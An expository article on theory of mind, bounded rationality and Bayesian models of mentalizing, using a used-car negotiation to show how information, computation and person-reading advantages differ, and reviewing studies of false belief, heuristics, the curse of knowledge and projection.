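# Theory of mind and quick social judgment when the other party knows or computes far more

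## What it means to read another mind, and how the other party can be ahead

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. A woman uses it when she sees her neighbour patting his pockets at the front door and concludes that he thinks he has lost his keys. Mentalizing means using theory of mind on a particular occasion, which a person who has the ability can still fail to do. Cognitive scientists study how children acquire theory of mind and which shortcuts adults take with it. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Both subjects become harder when the two parties are unequal, as when a buyer faces a seller who knows more about the car, or an amateur plays someone who sees ten moves further ahead.

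### Where the term comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) applied it to any creature that attributes states such as wanting, knowing and believing to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. A creature can have a theory of mind without being able to put it into words.

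Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas he could not reach. They then froze the tape and gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not give away the answer. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff favored the explanation that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They admitted that this experiment could not rule out a more ordinary explanation, that she was completing a sequence familiar from her own life.

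They also deliberately set aside whether the chimpanzee's theory was good or complete, because it was hard enough to find out whether she had one at all. For adult humans, the quality of the theory is the more interesting question, since nearly everyone has a theory of mind but people differ in how well theirs predicts a given person.

After thirty years of further work, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but that nobody had shown that they understand false beliefs. According to Discover Wildlife, Fumihiro Kano and his co-workers later found that apes expected an actor to search where he had last seen an object, even though the apes knew it was no longer there.

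### One trial of the false-belief test

False belief has a special place in this research because when a person's belief is true, a child can predict his action correctly without considering what he believes. If a child predicts that a boy will look for his chocolate in the cupboard where it is, she may be reasoning about his belief or only about where the chocolate is. The two kinds of reasoning give different predictions only when the boy is wrong. A correct prediction then shows, as Bloom and German (2000) explain, that the child expects him to act on his belief rather than on the chocolate's actual location.

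Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built their 1983 test on this reasoning. In the trial that PsyBlog retells, a boy called Maxi watches his mother put chocolate into a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest into a green cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

The right answer is the blue cupboard. According to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds got this right in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of the failure, since 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original hiding place in only about a fifth of cases. Most of the others knew where Maxi had last seen the object but still said he would look where it really was.

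Wimmer and Perner then continued the story by having the boy want either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. He believes that the object is still in its old place, so he will send the friend there and the rival to the other place. The object is actually in that other place, so his lie is accidentally true. Children who had passed the first question answered this harder one correctly 85% of the time, regardless of age. A child who can follow what someone believes can thus usually follow what that person would try to make others believe.

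A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Bloom and German point out that the child must also keep track of two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations, so a child might fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding belief. The age at which children succeed varies with the details of the task, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same change worldwide, from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Some experimenters dropped the spoken question, recorded where younger children looked, and reported signs of sensitivity to false belief well before that age. Rakoczy's *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind* reviews those findings and the replication crisis that followed. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) observe that researchers have argued for more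 than forty years about when the capacity emerges and how to measure it.

In the Maxi test, the child knows more than Maxi does, so she can predict what he will do by setting aside the part of her knowledge that he lacks. A buyer facing an informed seller has the opposite task. She may be quite sure that he knows the condition of the gearbox, but she doesn't know it herself, so she can't work out what he knows by subtracting from her own knowledge. Someone can be excellent at the Maxi test and still be poorly equipped to deal with the seller.

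### Theory or simulation

Two accounts compete to explain how people understand other minds. According to the first, which philosophers call theory-theory, a person has a tacit set of rules about minds, such as that people look for things where they last saw them, and applies them much as a speaker applies grammar. According to the second, simulation, she uses her own mind as the model. She imagines standing where Maxi stands, having seen what he saw, and notes what she would do. Premack and Woodruff considered a version of simulation, which they called "empathy", and proposed a way to test it. If Sarah merely chose what she would do in the man's position, her choices should not depend on who the man was. But she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, and two times out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. They counted this against empathy,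 but it is weak evidence, since Sarah may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each man rather than predicting anything. They also noticed that the accounts start to merge as simulation becomes more careful, because to imagine being a three-year-old, one must already know what three-year-olds know. The accounts still differ in the errors they lead one to expect, since people who simulate should go wrong where the other mind differs from their own, and people who use a theory should go wrong where its rules are false.

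### Bounded rationality and the two schools

Either method takes time and evidence, and people are usually short of both. The economist Herbert Simon based a theory of choice on that shortage. *A Behavioural Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes the "economic man" of traditional theory as having ample knowledge of his situation and enough computational skill to find the best course of action open to him. Real people have less of both. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's "limitations of both knowledge and computational capacity". A person can be short of one without being short of the other.

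Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, in which a decision-maker decides in advance what would be good enough, looks at options as they come, and takes the first that qualifies. For example, a car buyer might want something under $9,000 with less than 60,000 miles on it and buy the first such car she finds. Her rule is a heuristic, a rule of judgment that ignores part of the available information to save time or effort, because she never looks at the rest of the market. Sometimes there is no alternative to a heuristic. Solving chess by examining every line of play would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to a comparison by Simon repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry.

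Psychologists have studied heuristics with two different aims. From the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for cases where heuristics fail. In one of their problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives off, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time. When asked how likely it was that the cab was Blue, people most often said 80%, which was also the median answer. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and also 17 of the 85 Green ones, so when he says "Blue" he is right 12 times in 29, or about 41%. Several hundred people answered slight variations of the problem, and they typically gave the witness's reliability as their answer and ignored how rare Blue cabs are.

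Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which environments a heuristic does well in, and they write each heuristic as a procedure that can be run and scored. To judge which of two cities is larger using their take-the-best rule, a person starts with the most reliable clue, perhaps whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and ignores everything else. If the clue does not separate the cities, the person moves to the next most reliable one, and guesses when the clues run out.

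Both schools accept that heuristics are biased, but they disagree about whether a bias is therefore a mistake. Gigerenzer charges Kahneman and Tversky with counting every bias as an error; they replied that the dispute was merely about words. The dispute is at least partly substantive, because some of the errors depend on how the experimenter sets the task. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people guess from a short description whether a man is a lawyer or an engineer, and they neglect how many of each are in the group. The neglect disappeared when Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank let participants draw the descriptions blindly from an urn. Critics of the cab problem add that its "correct" answer depends on a theory of how witnesses testify, which the problem does not supply.

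The success of take-the-best depends on its surroundings, which is a problem when judging people, because a person who knows which clue a buyer relies on can supply it. The problem doesn't arise when someone uses a football team as a clue to a city's size, since cities don't acquire teams to seem larger.

### One car, three advantages

Suppose a buyer has one afternoon to decide on a used hatchback with an asking price of $9,000. The dealer knows, but the buyer does not, that the gearbox slips when it is hot and that the repair costs $2,000. This is an example of information asymmetry, where one party knows relevant facts that the other does not.

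Suppose the dealer also has software that works through every combination of price, loan, warranty and trade-in for the buyer's old car, and picks a counter-offer for each reply she might make. All the terms are on the desk in front of both of them, and she could in principle do the same calculation, but she would not finish it by closing time. Suppose too that the dealer has watched many customers and can tell that this one, whatever she says about her limit, will stop objecting once he mentions another viewing at four o'clock. She may not know this about herself. Both are cases of capacity asymmetry, in which one party can process far more than the other, by considering more hypotheses, looking more steps ahead, or using a better model of the other party. They should still be treated separately, because the software can search contract terms without any information about this buyer.

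A large dealership might have all three advantages. Other sellers of the same car would have only one:

- A retired man selling privately has driven it for six years. He knows about the gearbox, is slow with figures, and has never met the buyer. He is ahead on facts alone.
- A trader bought it at auction this morning and has seen only the inspection report, which he hands to her. He knows no more about the car than she does and nothing about her, but his software can price the deal in every form. He is ahead on computation alone.
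- The buyer's sister-in-law inherited it last week. She knows nothing about cars and hates arithmetic. She does know, after twenty years of family dinners, that the buyer will pay a few hundred dollars to end an awkward conversation.

The sister-in-law's advantage is partly that she has more facts, though about a person rather than a gearbox, so the line between having more facts and reading someone better is not perfectly sharp. A practical way to draw it is to imagine each party sharing what they know. If the retired man says "the gearbox slips", his advantage is gone. If the trader hands over all his price data, the buyer still has only an afternoon to work through it. The sister-in-law could describe every one of those dinners to a stranger, who might still be unable to say what the buyer will do next. She has skill at turning observations into predictions, and Premack and Woodruff left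 the question of how good a theory of mind is for later.

Mathematics gives the clearest example of how one party can still be ahead when the other is missing no facts. The statistician Leonard Savage, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. What she already knows determines the digit, but she still has to compute it, and the computation may cost more than the bet is worth. She will lose money to an opponent who has done the computation, even though he has hidden nothing from her.

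The buyer's own mentalizing also fails in a different way against each of the three advantages. With the retired man, she can at least represent the gap in knowledge ("he knows how it drives") and ask. She fully understands the trader's aim, but to predict his next offer she would have to do the calculation that she cannot finish. Putting herself in her sister-in-law's place helps only if she can see herself as her sister-in-law sees her.

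The stronger party may be on her side. A friend who is a mechanic may hear a problem with the gearbox on the test drive and tell her. A broker working for her can run the same search over loans and warranties as the trader's software, and a husband who knows that she gives in to end awkward conversations can negotiate for her. Even the seller's interests partly match hers. If she would pay up to $9,500 for the car, repair included, and he would accept $8,000, every price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, and they are opponents only over how to divide the $1,500. The stronger party can use its superior knowledge of her to find a deal that suits her or to find the most she will put up with, and she may be unable to tell which it is doing for quite some time.

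## The full calculation, its cost, and when a shortcut does as well

To find out which of these the stronger party is doing, the buyer has to reason backwards, from the offers it makes to what it wants and believes. Bayes' rule is the exact method for reasoning from effects to causes, and cognitive scientists have used it to write down what a complete act of mentalizing would involve:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

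The left side is the probability that a person has a certain belief and desire, given what she has just done. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable that action would be for someone with that belief and desire. The second term, the prior, is how probable the combination was before she acted. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination being considered, then scales the results to add up to 1. Researchers call this approach Bayesian theory of mind.

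### A walk past a café

Suppose a woman walks past a near café and has lunch at a far one. The walk to the near café takes away 1 unit of enjoyment and the walk to the far one takes away 3. Lunch at the café she prefers gives her 5 units and lunch at the other gives her 3. If she prefers the near café, she ends up with 5 − 1 = 4 by going there and 3 − 3 = 0 by going to the far one. If she prefers the far café, she ends up with 2 either way.

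People do not always take their best option, so modellers usually make the probability of a choice proportional to exp(net value), a rule called softmax. The probability of going to the far café is then 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018, for someone who prefers the near one, and 0.5 for someone who prefers the far one. An observer who began with even odds should now put the probability that the woman prefers the far café at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.018), or about 0.965.

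The observer would have learned much less if she had stopped at the near café. The probability that she prefers it would have risen only to 0.66, because half the people who prefer the far café stop at the near one to avoid the long walk. The prior also matters. If only one person in ten prefers the far café, the probability that she does is 0.76 after the same long walk.

So far the observer has ignored what the woman believes. Suppose that, whichever café she prefers, there is a one-in-ten chance she thinks the near one is shut today, and that anyone who thinks so goes to the far one. Someone who prefers the near café now takes the long walk with probability 0.116, and someone who prefers the far one takes it with probability 0.55. After the observer sees the long walk, the probability that she prefers the far café is 0.83, down from 0.965 when beliefs were ignored, and the probability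 that she thinks the near one is shut rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The observer has to estimate her belief and her desire together because either could explain the walk.

The softmax rule also has an adjustable multiplier, β, which changes exp(net value) to exp(β × net value). The example uses β = 1. At β = 0, people choose at random, so the walk provides no evidence. When β is high, even a short detour is close to proof.

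### How closely people's judgments follow the formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's judgments with this kind of arithmetic. Sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

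In some mazes a solid wall stood between the alien and goals A and B. While the alien was still going around the wall, viewers gave A and B similar probabilities, because its route was about the shortest path to either one. In other mazes the wall had a gap. When an alien went around that wall, viewers rated B as less likely. As Bayes' rule requires, they took into account that an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap.

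Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tried several versions of the model. In the one that fit best, the alien could change its goal after each step with a probability of 0.25, so recent steps counted for more than early ones. They also tried a heuristic that uses only the last step and takes the goal to be whatever the alien has just moved towards. For many paths, in these mazes and in everyday life, the heuristic gives nearly the same answers as the full calculation, so the experimenters had to include some awkward routes to distinguish the two.

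Every alien in that model knows the whole maze, so none can have a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that restriction in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their model has separate terms for what a person can see from where he stands, how he revises his beliefs, and how he then plans. In their main example, a student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although there was no Mexican truck in the scene, viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The model inferred the same.

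In the first experiment, 16 people judged the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In the second, viewers knew which food he preferred but could not see the food carts, and had to infer each cart's location from his path. The table gives the correlation between average human judgments and the predictions of each of four models.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden cart locations |
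|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Same, but the student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Same, but walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Heuristic based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement heuristic did as well as the full model for beliefs, but clearly worse for desires and hidden locations. Even for beliefs, its estimates were cruder, falling mostly into two clusters while people's were spread out. Baker and colleagues also had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 weights for the first and 48 for the second.

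These correlations measure agreement with other human observers. They can't show that the observers were right, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no desires. The experimenters also excluded five scenes from the analysis because the triangle's path made no sense as rational behaviour, though real people sometimes act irrationally too.

### What the calculation costs

An observer who considers 10 possible desires and 10 possible beliefs has 100 combinations to check. If she also considers 10 beliefs the other person might have about her own beliefs, she has 1,000, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. A car buyer has already reached the third layer when she asks what the dealer wants, what he believes about the gearbox and what he thinks she believes about it.

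Ten beliefs is also a very short list. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, counted what an observer would have to consider when watching someone find the way out of a small maze. Four exits of different colours can be arranged in 24 ways. If each of the 260 squares in a 13-by-20 grid can be either wall or open, there are 2²⁶⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸. Even the model they call "full" uses a shortcut, replacing all of these with two possibilities: either the walker knows the true layout, or he assumes that every square he hasn't seen is open.

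The likelihood also takes a lot of computation. For every combination of belief and desire, the observer must work out what a person who held them would do, which means solving that person's planning problem. In the café example, this takes one subtraction per option. With the trader's pricing software, it would take the same search that the buyer could not finish in an afternoon, even if she had only a short list of possible motives to consider. If the other party plans further ahead than she can, she may assign a low probability to its best move and then attribute that move to the wrong desire.

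Baker and colleagues claim that people's answers match the results of the full calculation, not that people carry it all out in their heads. They accept that their own method could become unworkable in more complex settings. They suggest an alternative that needs less computation, in which the observer infers desires from a provisional guess about beliefs and then uses those desires to revise the guess. With 10 possible beliefs, 10 possible desires and one working guess at a time, the observer checks 20 combinations per round instead of all 100.

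### How much thinking is worth doing

In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2019, people can choose well or badly how much to think. The best procedure is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. As Pöppel and Kopp summarise it, people may still be maximising expected utility within their limits, and heuristics arise because they usually give good results for little effort.

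Suppose a quick guess about someone's preference is right 80% of the time and ten minutes of careful thought raises this to 90%. If a correct guess is worth $2, because it means a slightly better lunch with a colleague, the careful thought gains 20 cents on average and isn't worth ten minutes. If a correct guess takes $1,000 off the price of a car, the same ten minutes gain $100 on average. Deciding when to stop thinking therefore requires weighing the expected gain against the time, whereas Simon's satisficing buyer stops when an option meets a standard she set beforehand.

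Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, use the idea to explain why people make systematic errors. On their account, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they approximate an inference or plan only a short way ahead. But a theorist who can wait until after seeing an error to decide how much effort thinking takes can make almost any error look rational. The account makes a testable prediction only when someone has measured or fixed that effort in advance. It also doesn't explain how a person finds the best procedure, since comparing procedures takes effort too.

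### Starting simple and switching when surprised

Pöppel and Kopp tested one answer to that last problem on real behaviour. They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through small mazes and collected 687 complete paths. Each person got six mazes, two under each of three conditions. In the first condition, participants saw the whole maze and a single exit. In the second, they saw the whole maze with four exits but could not tell which exit was theirs until it came into view. In the third, they knew where the exit was but saw only the squares within three steps of the figure.

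The full model considered all 192 combinations of goal, belief about the exits and knowledge of the walls. Pöppel and Kopp also built three simple models, one for each condition. The simplest assumed that the walker knew everything the observer knew, so it had to infer only his goal.

Their switching rule starts with that simplest model. After each step, it adds to a running total the negative logarithm of the probability that the current model gave the step, so a step with probability 0.5 adds 0.7 and a step with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. When the total passes a threshold, initially 20, the rule adopts whichever of the three simple models best explains the path so far. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid repeating this check too often.

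The same logarithmic score measures how well each model predicted the walkers' steps, and lower is better. The switching rule averaged 34.2 and took 2.6 milliseconds per path, while the full model averaged 43.7 and took 33.2 milliseconds. No simple model beat the full model overall when used alone. Most of the switching rule's advantage came from the condition in which walkers could see the whole maze and its one exit, where the rule scored 13.1 and the full model 29.1. When walkers had to search among four exits, the two scored almost the same, with 48.8 for the rule and 48.9 for the full model.

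According to Pöppel and Kopp, the full model did worse because it could seldom rule anything out, so for much of a path it gave almost every possible next step about the same probability. A simple model makes a fixed assumption and predicts well when that assumption is correct. The comparison favours switching in one way, because the experimenters designed the simple models to match the three situations they had created. Someone judging a stranger may not have a suitable model to switch to.

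### Allowing for the other person's mistakes

All these models allow for errors, but only small random ones in single steps. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, point out that people also make bad plans and lock themselves out of their houses. In their model, the person being watched plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. He may also do something he did not intend, or briefly confuse his goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when he wants to spell "pear".

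In one puzzle, a character wants a red gem that lies behind two locked doors. Each key works only once. He uses a key on the first door without collecting the others he needs, and gets stuck at the second. Human viewers recognised that he wanted the red gem as soon as he opened the first door, though they could see that he would never reach it. At that moment, the standard softmax model lowered the probability that he wanted the red gem and raised the probability that he wanted a yellow one, the only gem he could still reach without a key. A model that assumes people plan competently tends to treat what they ended up with as what they wanted, so it would treat a car buyer who signs an expensive loan as having wanted one.

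Eighteen people judged 16 animations of this kind. Of the models compared, the one that allowed for planning errors and slips best predicted their average judgments, with a correlation of 0.87, though it did slightly worse than simpler models on the animations where the character only slipped. Allowing for mistakes also takes more computation, because every possible plan comes with possible ways of getting it wrong. Alanqary and colleagues could not compute the answer exactly, so they approximated it by following 300 sampled possibilities at a time and averaging ten runs.

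### One candidate explanation at a time

In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose replacing the long list of weighted possibilities with a search that stops early. They start with how a person's beliefs form, which depends on what she has come across, in what order, from whom, and how credible the source was. For example, suppose Sam reads "chocolate" on the label of a closed bag that actually contains popcorn. If the label is her only information, an observer should conclude that she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts told her beforehand that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, the observer should conclude that she believes the friend.

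In this account, the observer thinks of a possible explanation for Sam's behaviour, scores how well it fits from 0 to 1, and tries another if he isn't confident enough. His limited sophistication caps how many he can try. If he reaches the cap and still isn't confident enough, he rejects the explanation and as a result relies less on the relationships it depended on, such as Sam's trust in a particular friend.

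Gurney and Marsella say that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given instead of deriving them from a person's history. This fairly describes the 2009 maze model, but less so the 2017 food-truck model, which calculates how the student's beliefs change with what he sees. Neither model deals with hearsay or trust, so the new proposal covers something they leave out.

Its measure of confidence can be high even when no explanation fits well. In Gurney and Marsella's example formula, confidence after trying several explanations is 1 minus the product of (1 − fit) over all of them. Three explanations that each fit only 0.6 give 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, which passes the threshold of 0.9 in their simulation. They acknowledge that high confidence here means the behaviour makes sense somehow, and that the chosen explanation need not be the only good one. A person using such a rule could feel sure they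 understood a seller while several quite different motives remained possible.

The proposal is untested, since Gurney and Marsella collected no data from participants and their simulation shows only that the definitions work together without contradiction. They say what would count against it, including evidence that people keep track of many possibilities at once, or that a failed attempt to understand someone has no effect on the next. They leave several formulas open, including the one for scoring fit, so an experimenter would have to choose them before running most tests.

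### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

Shortcuts take less computation than the full calculation, and they can also be more accurate. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into bias squared, variance, and noise that no rule can remove. Bias is how far a rule's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if the observer had seen different evidence. A rule that ignores some of the evidence usually has more bias but less variance. When evidence is scarce, the lower variance can reduce error more than the added bias increases it.

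Suppose a colleague goes to the far café on 60% of days, deciding independently each day, and an observer wants to estimate that percentage. The observer could use the share of lunches so far that she spent there. This estimate is unbiased, but after four lunches its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. The observer could instead ignore her record and always guess 50%. That guess has zero variance and a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01, so its expected squared error is a sixth as large. The two methods have equal expected squared error after 24 lunches, and beyond that the observed share is more accurate. If the colleague goes there on 90% of days, the observed share is more accurate from the first lunch, when its variance is 0.09 and the fixed guess has a squared bias of 0.16.

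A Bayesian who knew how lunch habits vary among colleagues could do better than both rules on average, by starting from the typical habit and giving the record more weight as it grew. In the mazes, too, an exact calculation with accurate priors and likelihoods could not have scored worse on average than the switching rule, so the full model's assumptions about the walkers must have been partly wrong. The bias-variance argument supports the use of shortcuts by people who have little evidence and don't know the right prior, as is usual when judging a stranger.

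The argument, like take-the-best, also requires an environment that doesn't adapt to the rule. Suppose a food critic rates cafés by watching who walks past one to reach another, and the owner of the far café finds out. He can pay people to make the walk whatever their taste. The walk is then equally likely for both kinds of customer, so the critic should stay at even odds, but if he keeps using the old likelihoods he will still arrive at 0.965. His rule may have a low average error over ordinary lunch hours, but that average doesn't apply when an opponent can choose the cases.

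## Guessing from oneself and from the person's group

An observer who knows little about a stranger can guess at the stranger's thoughts and wishes by starting from her own mind, which she knows well. This is called projection. People who project often overestimate how close the other person's view is to their own, an error called egocentric bias. An observer can also start from the group the stranger seems to belong to, such as car dealers or people from her home town. Both shortcuts are quick, and either supplies the prior that a Bayesian calculation needs.

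### Adjusting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people start from their own view, move away from it in steps, and stop too early. Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, describe the best-known task used by Epley's group. A man leaves a friend a voicemail about a dance class, saying that he can't think of a better way to spend his Tuesday evenings. Readers have learned that the class was dull, so they hear sarcasm that the friend has no reason to hear. Readers who judged how the friend would take the message expected her to hear less sarcasm than a separate group of readers heard themselves, but still more than she had reason to.

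Suppose a reader rates the message 6 on a scale from 1 (sincere) to 7 (sarcastic), and would accept anything from 1 to 4 as a plausible guess about the friend. If she starts at 6 and moves down a point at a time until she reaches a plausible guess, she stops at 4, the one nearest her own rating. Someone with the same information who started at 1 would stay there, so the two guesses differ only because of where each person began.

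On this account, people should be more biased when short of time, because they take fewer steps, and less biased when rewarded for accuracy, because they continue past the first plausible answer. Epley and colleagues found both effects. People also took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than to say they would see it the same way. Their bias grew when they were more inclined to accept plausible values they reached early.

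The effects of time and money don't establish that people adjust in steps, because a rival view could also explain them. On that view, which Damen and colleagues summarise, people consider both perspectives from the start but struggle to suppress their own. Suppression could also take time and respond to rewards. The result about accepting early values fits the stepwise account more closely, since it concerns where the search stops. On either view, reducing the error takes effort, so it may sometimes be sensible to leave it uncorrected, as when a wrong guess about a friend's dance class would do little harm.

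### The violin in the red container

Researchers call egocentric bias the curse of knowledge when it comes from knowing something the other person doesn't. Nearly all adults name the right cupboard in the Maxi test, so it is too easy to reveal the bias in them. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked for percentages instead of a single answer.

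In Birch and Bloom's story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the containers, so the red one is now where the blue one was. Some participants learned that the violin was in the red container, and others learned only that it was in "another container". Vicki's belief is the same either way. Participants who knew where the violin was gave an average probability of 34% that she would look in the red container, compared with 23% among those who didn't know. The rearrangement makes this error plausible, because Vicki might return to the old spot and find the red container there. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's knowledge biases their predictions more when they can think of a reason why someone without that knowledge might act in line with it.

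Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with large samples and found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large. They calculated that the original study had less than a 33% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, give the effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. It was 0.469 in the original study and 0.20 in the replications combined, only three of which were statistically significant on their own. If answers were equally spread out in both, the original eleven-point difference shrinks to about five points in the replications.

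Farrar and Ostojić then ran three experiments with 1,308 people and got a d of 0.39, computed in the same way. So the effect is probably real, and probably between five and ten percentage points. It is an average shift in how people assign probabilities, and most of them still understand that Vicki has a false belief.

It may also be several effects with one name. Psychologists often group the violin error with hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an answer overestimate how well they or others could have known it beforehand. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) reports both errors across the lifespan, but they did not correlate, so someone prone to hindsight bias is not especially likely to misjudge Vicki.

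### How the informed side misreads the uninformed

*Children Are Cursed* found that 3- to 5-year-olds overestimated what another person knew when they themselves knew more, but did not underestimate it when they knew less. If adults are the same, it is the better-informed person, usually the seller in a sale, who misjudges the difference in knowledge.

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named the curse of knowledge in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). One group of participants forecast companies' earnings from earlier figures. Another group learned the actual earnings and had to estimate the first group's forecasts. The informed participants would have done better to ignore the actual earnings. Instead, they overestimated how much the first group could have known, and their estimates were too close to the actual figures.

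In the market version, informed participants traded assets whose payoff depended on the uninformed group's forecasts, so anyone who let the true earnings influence them stood to lose money. Trading cut the bias by about half. Markets can reduce bias because less biased traders can profit from more biased ones, and their trades pull the price towards the right value. But about half the bias remained, despite the competition and the money at stake. A dealer and a buyer alone in an office have no such competition to correct them.

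In economic models of unequal information, the informed side can usually work out exactly what the uninformed side believes. The experiment suggests that real sellers can't quite do this, and that they lose money as a result. Suppose the hatchback would be worth $9,000 to the buyer if it were sound and $7,000 with the slipping gearbox. She thinks there is a 10% chance of such a fault, so she would pay up to $8,800. The dealer has felt the gearbox slip every time he moved the car, and he assumes that she must be suspicious too. If he thinks she puts the chance at 40%, he expects her to pay no more than $8,200. If he accepts that price, he gives up $600 that she would have been willing to pay.

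The buyer can't rely on the dealer making this mistake, because a dealer with records of what hundreds of customers have paid doesn't need to imagine how the car looks to them. The same bias can also spoil good advice. Her friend the mechanic may tell her that the gearbox "flares between second and third" and assume she understands that she shouldn't buy the car.

### Dawes's defence of projection

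Projection isn't always a mistake, though for a while psychologists were too quick to treat it as one. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated on average that about 62% of their fellow students would agree. Those who refused estimated that about 67% would refuse. Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect, because each group thought its own choice was the more common one.

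Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that people on both sides could be reasoning correctly. Let p be the share of students who would wear the board. Someone with no idea what p is can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. She does have one piece of evidence, which is that she herself agreed. The probability of drawing a person who agrees is p, so Bayes' rule turns the flat prior into the density 2p, and the share she should expect is

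∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, a student who refused should expect two-thirds to refuse. The students' estimates of 62% and 67% are close to the formula's two-thirds. The two groups disagree because each student is reasoning from a sample of one, their own choice.

Dawes's argument also implies that this influence should fade quickly as a person learns what others chose, because her own choice is a single observation and deserves the same weight as anybody else's. If she learns that twenty randomly chosen people all gave the same answer to a question, she should expect 22/23 of the population to agree with it if she gave that answer too, and 21/23 if she didn't. Her own answer should move her estimate by only about four percentage points. Dawes's formula justifies projecting when one knows nothing else, but people go on doing it after they have learned more. In a 1994 study,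 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement still found bias when they gave people unanimous answers from twenty others. In another of their experiments, people's estimates depended more on their own response than on another person's.

The argument also requires that the observer and the other person come from the same population. If she thinks there is a probability r that they do, and that otherwise her own choice tells her nothing, the chance that he agrees with her is

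r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/2.

This falls from 67% when r is 1 to 58% when r is a half, and to an even chance when r is 0.

Suppose that 90% of ordinary car owners would tell a buyer about a known fault, but only 30% of dealers would. A buyer who would mention it herself, and who knows nothing else, expects two-thirds of sellers to do the same. That is too low for ordinary owners and more than twice the true figure for dealers. If nine friends all say that they would mention the fault too, she has ten agreeing answers out of ten, and the formula gives 11/12, or 92%. She is now more confident about dealers but further from the truth, because all her evidence is about ordinary owners.

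People can belong to different populations in this sense just because they are in different situations. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, studied buyers and sellers. People value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, and people who don't own it fail to appreciate this. A buyer who guesses a seller's price by asking herself what she would accept for the car will tend to guess too low, because she has never owned it. She may then think the seller is greedy, and Dunning and colleagues describe how such misunderstandings lead to hostility and a sense of unfairness.

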